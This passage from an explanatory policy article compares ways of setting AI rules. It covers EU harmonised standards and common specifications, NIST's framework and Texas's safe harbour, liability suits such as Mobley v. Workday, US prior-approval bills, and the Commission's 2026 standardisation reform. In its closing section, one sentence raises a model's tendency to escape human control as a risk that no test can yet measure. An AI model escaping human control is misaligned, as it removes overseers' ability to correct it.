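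In the EU, the Commission can set technical requirements itself by adopting common specifications. In 2022 it did this for HIV tests and other high-risk diagnostics, with requirements including minimum sample numbers and performance levels. But laboratories had decades of experience measuring whether an HIV test works, and nobody has comparable experience measuring bias in hiring tools.

Article 41 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, sets two conditions for a common specification. First, the standards bodies must have refused the Commission's request, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate. Second, there must be no cited standard for the relevant requirements, and none expected "within a reasonable period".

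CEN and CENELEC missed the August 2025 deadline, which meets the first condition for data. The second condition is less certain, because JTC 21 is still drafting and could finish in 2027. If the Commission waits until it is sure the standards will be late, it will have little time to write a replacement before December 2027. It would also have to consult an advisory forum and put the text to a committee of member states.

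Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade, recommends that the Commission adopt common specifications only in well-defined exceptional cases, and calls for clearer safeguards on openness and participation. The call for safeguards is reasonable, because a common specification written by a few officials behind closed doors would have the same defect that campaigners see in JTC 21.

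The European Disability Forum goes further. Its deputy director, Alejandro Moledo del Río, said at the hearing that the EU should not outsource harmonised standards to the standards bodies at all, according to the EESC. He wants an accountable public body with balanced representation to develop them, and gave as a good example the US Access Board, a federal agency that writes accessibility requirements for buildings and technology. Of its 25 board members, 12 represent federal departments and 13 are members of the public, most of them people with disabilities.

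A similar board for hiring tools could reserve seats for job applicants, who have no seats on JTC 21. But it might not be any faster, since the Access Board began revising its requirements for government technology in 2006 and did not publish the final rule until January 2017. DIGITALEUROPE's *A European standardisation system fit for global influence* (2025) opposes creating a European standardisation agency and favours giving the EU's existing forums more resources. But those forums coordinate and advise, so they could not take over the drafting from CEN and CENELEC.

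### Voluntary frameworks and safe harbours

In January 2021, Congress told NIST to write a framework for managing AI risks. NIST published it two years later, after receiving comments from more than 240 organisations. The *AI Risk Management Framework* divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Companies decide which parts to apply and how much risk to accept. In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, about nine months after President Biden asked for one.

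Supporters of voluntary standards argue that they can cover new technology sooner than mandatory ones because a mistake in them does less damage. If NIST recommends a poor test, companies can ignore it. Voluntary standards also don't require anyone to decide in advance which products are dangerous enough to regulate.

A state can reward companies for using NIST's framework without requiring it. Since January 2026, Texas has banned, among other things, developing AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, offered a defence to companies that followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, but legislators postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect.

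Such a defence gives a company a reason to look for problems it might otherwise prefer not to find. But it is hard to decide what "substantially complies" means when the framework contains no pass marks. If the ranking firm measured its tool's bias, found a large gap and wrote down why it considered the gap acceptable, it could plausibly claim to have followed all four functions.

The federal government can also change a framework without a vote in Congress. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A state law that refers to the latest version of a NIST document would adopt any such change automatically, whether or not the state's legislators agreed.

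### Liability without prescribed methods

Those who favour liability would let each developer choose its methods and make it pay for the harm it causes. A court rules after harm has occurred, so it doesn't have to predict what could go wrong, as a regulator does. Liability also gives the developer a reason to do more than the minimum, because compensation depends on the damage, not on whether the firm completed a checklist.

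The American case *Mobley v. Workday* is testing this approach for hiring tools. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. Workday denies the claims. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed him to sue Workday itself, as an agent of the employers. In May 2025 she let his age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. No law had required Workday to run a particular bias test, but the court can make the company hand over evidence that an outsider could not get.

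Liability deters a developer only if victims discover the harm and can prove it. Suppose a fault in the ranking tool costs 200 applicants €5,000 each, or €1 million in total, and a test costing €20,000 would have caught it. If every victim could recover the loss, the firm would run the test. If only two find out and win, the fault costs the firm €10,000, and skipping the test is cheaper. Group claims like Mobley's reduce this problem but don't remove it, because somebody still has to notice the pattern.

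Very large harms are hard to deter through liability for another reason. A firm with a turnover of €4 million cannot pay €100 million in damages, so being liable for the last €96 million or so gives it no extra reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance would help, but an insurer would want to know how the firm tests its product before setting a premium, and would probably ask for a standard.

The EU has partly given up on using liability law for AI. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive to make it easier for people harmed by AI to prove fault, and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The new product liability directive remains, but it doesn't cover a lost job opportunity.

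### Approval before release

The argument for prior approval is that courts and inspectors act too late to prevent some kinds of harm. If a model helped someone build a biological weapon, compensation after an attack would be of little use, and the company might not survive to pay it. Approval also requires the company to persuade the regulator before it can sell anything, whereas under a presumption of conformity the authority has to prove that something is wrong.

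Three proposals from members of the US Congress move towards this model, as the news site Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to have frontier models evaluated and to block dangerous ones. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Main mechanism | Position on standards and timing |
|---|---|---|
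| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Approval before a company releases an advanced model | The regulator decides before release |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Evaluations and a power to block | No binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Most measures would start after 18 months |

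Only the MONITOR Act would require approval in every case it covers. The other two would let a company release a model unless the regulator intervened, so the regulator would have to notice the danger in time.

All three also leave a problem that standards are meant to solve. A regulator needs a reason to refuse a model, and a company needs to know the possible reasons in advance to avoid a refusal. Without published criteria, the regulator would have to judge each model separately. That may be sensible while the science is still developing, but companies would find it harder to plan, and courts would find it harder to tell whether the regulator had treated two companies alike.

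Approval would be a poor fit for the ranking firm, which updates its tool every month. If each review took 90 days, the firm would have three newer versions ready by the time the first was approved. The US Food and Drug Administration has addressed this problem for medical devices by letting a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes along with the device, then make those changes without a new application. This works best when the manufacturer can predict the changes, which is harder for a general-purpose model that may gain unexpected abilities in training.

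### Comparing the models

| Model | Speed | Expertise | Democratic control | Flexibility | Trade | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption | Slow: 41 months to the first AI citation | Mostly from industry and other outside experts | Indirect, through the Commission and courts | High: other methods are allowed | Easier where the text follows ISO and IEC | An authority must rebut the presumption |
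| State-written rules | Fast for simple rules | Whatever the state can hire or consult | Direct, in a democracy | Low, unless the law accepts equivalents | National rules may conflict | Easiest if the rule contains a number |
| Voluntary framework | About two years for NIST's | Broad, through consultation | Weak | Very high | Few barriers | None without a law or contract |
| Liability | Applies at once, but rulings take years | Each side's expert witnesses | Courts apply general laws | Very high | Results vary between courts | Depends on victims suing |
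| Prior approval | A delay for every product | A permanent expert staff | Direct, through the regulator's mandate | Depends on the criteria | Each country may want its own approval | Strong: no approval, no release |

Under World Trade Organization rules, governments must base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A company that sells an image generator in both China and the EU already has to meet China's label-size requirements and the EU's separate marking rules. At the March hearing, Jan Rempala, representing BusinessEurope, called the link to ISO essential to keep the global market from fragmenting.

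ANEC, the consumer organisation, wants the EU to decide when ISO and IEC work is suitable for a harmonised standard and to make sure that this work fits EU values. ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act define risk differently, which supports ANEC's position.

Most governments combine the models. The EU pairs a presumption of conformity with common specifications and product liability, while Texas pairs a ban with a safe harbour. Governments disagree mostly about which model should come first and what should happen when it fails.

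### The Commission's proposal of 6 October 2026

The Commission wants to keep the presumption as the main route and make it faster. Its proposed Standardisation Regulation would replace the 2012 one and cover all products, not only AI. KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*, from a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, traces the reform to January 2025, when the Commission made it part of its plan for competitiveness. According to EUbusiness, the proposal would:

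- set clearer deadlines for the standards that the Commission requests
- clarify when the Commission may use common specifications as a fallback
- allow interim documents to support conformity until the full standard is ready
- let other standards organisations contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised
- allow wider use of outside technical specifications, with safeguards
- give free access to standards developed under EU law, through dedicated repositories
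- strengthen the duty to involve small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities

The Commission estimates that these measures would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. *Norme tecniche per le imprese, dalla Commissione UE la proposta di regolamento* (Bonini, 2026) puts the expected savings at €300 million a year.

Four years would still be slow for AI. If the AI standards took four years from the Commission's first request, they would arrive in May 2027, about two years after their original deadline. EN 18286, the only one finished so far, was published three years and two months after that request, so it already beat the four-year target. The interim documents and the other organisations could therefore matter more for AI than the change in the average time.

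An interim technical specification might help the ranking firm, because CEN can publish one without the public enquiry that a full standard needs. If JTC 21 published its bias test in that form and the Commission cited it, the firm could get a presumption of conformity a year or more earlier. But applicants and unions would have had less chance to object to the test. The Commission could limit that risk by citing such specifications for a fixed period, so that the presumption lapses unless a full standard replaces them.

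ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an article from a Greek open-source organisation, says that perhaps the most important change in the revision of the EU's standardisation regulation is that the Commission could send its requests to bodies other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Many important software standards come from such bodies, and one of them, such as IEEE, might then be able to write a text with legal effect in Europe. The Commission would also gain some bargaining power, because it could turn to another body if a standard was late. It would have to check that the new body was open and balanced, or it might get a faster standard from an even narrower group.

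ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ also reports that the organisations would have to publish a list of all interested parties that help develop each standard. This comes close to what Corporate Europe Observatory has been asking of JTC 21. The list's value depends on whether it names the experts' employers and paying clients, or only the national bodies that appointed them.

The proposal would also set up an Expert Centre on European Standardisation for "strategic steering" and coordination between policies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). ANEC has asked for a permanent team inside the Commission, with legal, technical and consumer expertise, to check each standard against the law, which a centre that only steers would not do.

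The reform will probably come too late for the first high-risk duties. The EU took almost 17 months to adopt the current regulation, from the Commission's proposal in June 2011 to October 2012. At the same pace, the new one would be adopted in early March 2028, three months after the rules for hiring tools begin. It could still help with later standards and revisions of the first ones.

### How the interested groups responded

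Small firms were the quickest to publish detailed objections. Small Business Standards (SBS), SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation issued a statement two days after the proposal, which EUbusiness published in *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). They welcomed the plan to cite technical specifications because small firms could benefit from a presumption of conformity sooner. They also supported machine-readable standards.

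Their main worry is that the proposal seems to limit small-business representatives to "standardisation activities in support of Union legislation". That could be a loss in AI, because a representative who can join only after an international text from SC 42 reaches Europe has missed the stage when it was easiest to change. By 3 December the three organisations had expanded their concerns into SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which asks for stronger representation.

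They also fear that free access will leave the system short of money, because somebody has to replace the national bodies' lost sales. BusinessEurope brought up the cost of free access at the March hearing too. Before the proposal, Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology manufacturers, asked for a financially sustainable solution, tax incentives for companies that take part in standardisation, and funding for smaller ones. The tax incentives would mostly reward companies that already send experts, and would do little for trade unions and consumer groups, which generally have no taxable profits.

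Industry's other complaint is slow citation, which Rempala called a major issue. It has caused only a small part of the delay in AI so far, and faster citation won't help developers with the remaining standards until JTC 21 finishes writing them.

Adach, of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology, calls the reform "a welcome step in the right direction". Open-source communities stand to gain a lot from it. Many of them write software that companies build into regulated products, but they lack the resources to follow several committees.

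Consumer groups and unions had set out their demands before October. The consumer group ANEC wanted interim documents used only as a last resort and with every group involved, so the proposal's wider use of them will probably worry ANEC. It also asked for free but controlled, read-only access to standards in all EU languages, which is less than the Commission has offered. Guido De Jongh, speaking for the trade union confederation ETUC, told the hearing that participation fees shut out non-commercial groups and that businesses have historically developed standards for their own needs. A duty to "involve" unions won't change much if they still have to pay to attend.

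The small-business organisations, ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ and the Swedish trade board all want common specifications kept as a last resort. They fear fragmentation, with several procedures producing overlapping rules. The EU has already made this more likely, because it has been adding common specifications to many product laws through a separate package called Omnibus IV. ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ points out that the procedure proposed there differs from the one in the new regulation.

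Negotiators reached a provisional deal on that part of Omnibus IV on 9 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *New wave of EU simplifications for small mid-cap companies approved*. In its position on the package, the European Parliament wanted the new powers to last only until the revised standardisation law enters into force. It also wanted to be able to tell the Commission in detail why a common specification falls short of the law. The Commission would then decide whether to change its own text, which is a weaker check than a decision by another body.

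CEN, CENELEC and their national members have the most to lose from the proposal, because it would expose them to competition and reduce their sales. For the AI Act, standards bodies have at least accepted that companies may need other documents besides standards. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, from Danish Standards, which runs JTC 21's secretariat, explains the postponement partly as a way to give companies access to standards, common specifications and guidelines before the duties begin.

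### Where the sides part

People who disagree about how to regulate AI often disagree about facts, especially whether anyone can yet measure AI safety. Those who think a good test exists will want the law to require it and will see a voluntary framework as an excuse, while those who think the tests are poor will fear that a mandatory standard would entrench them. Both can be right about different risks. A committee could set a maximum error rate for face recognition today, but it could not set a similar limit on a model's tendency to escape human control. Prior approval is attractive for risks that can't yet be measured because it lets a regulator refuse a model on incomplete evidence, but this also means the regulator may refuse a safe one.

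They also disagree about how companies behave when nobody forces them. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 AI companies on how well their public disclosures showed they had kept voluntary promises to the White House. The average score was just over 50% overall and 17% for protecting models from theft. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, especially on security, where they can have good reason for secrecy. But a government relying on those promises could not have known which companies had kept them. Supporters of voluntary frameworks can answer that mandatory rules often fail too, as New York's bias-audit law did while the city barely enforced it. A legislature that makes a standard mandatory therefore has to fund inspectors, or the standard may achieve no more than a voluntary one.

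The other dispute is over whether the state has the expertise to write the rules or judge the products. The Commission has fewer AI experts to call on than JTC 21, but governments can hire more. Britain's AI Security Institute, set up by the government in 2023, has more than 100 technical staff and tests leading models before release, although companies give it access voluntarily. This suggests that a state can learn to judge frontier models if it pays for the experts. Judging hiring tools, medical devices and credit scoring takes different knowledge in each case, and no government has yet built a staff that covers them all. To write its own standards for those uses, a state would have to borrow many of its experts from the same companies that send them to JTC 21.
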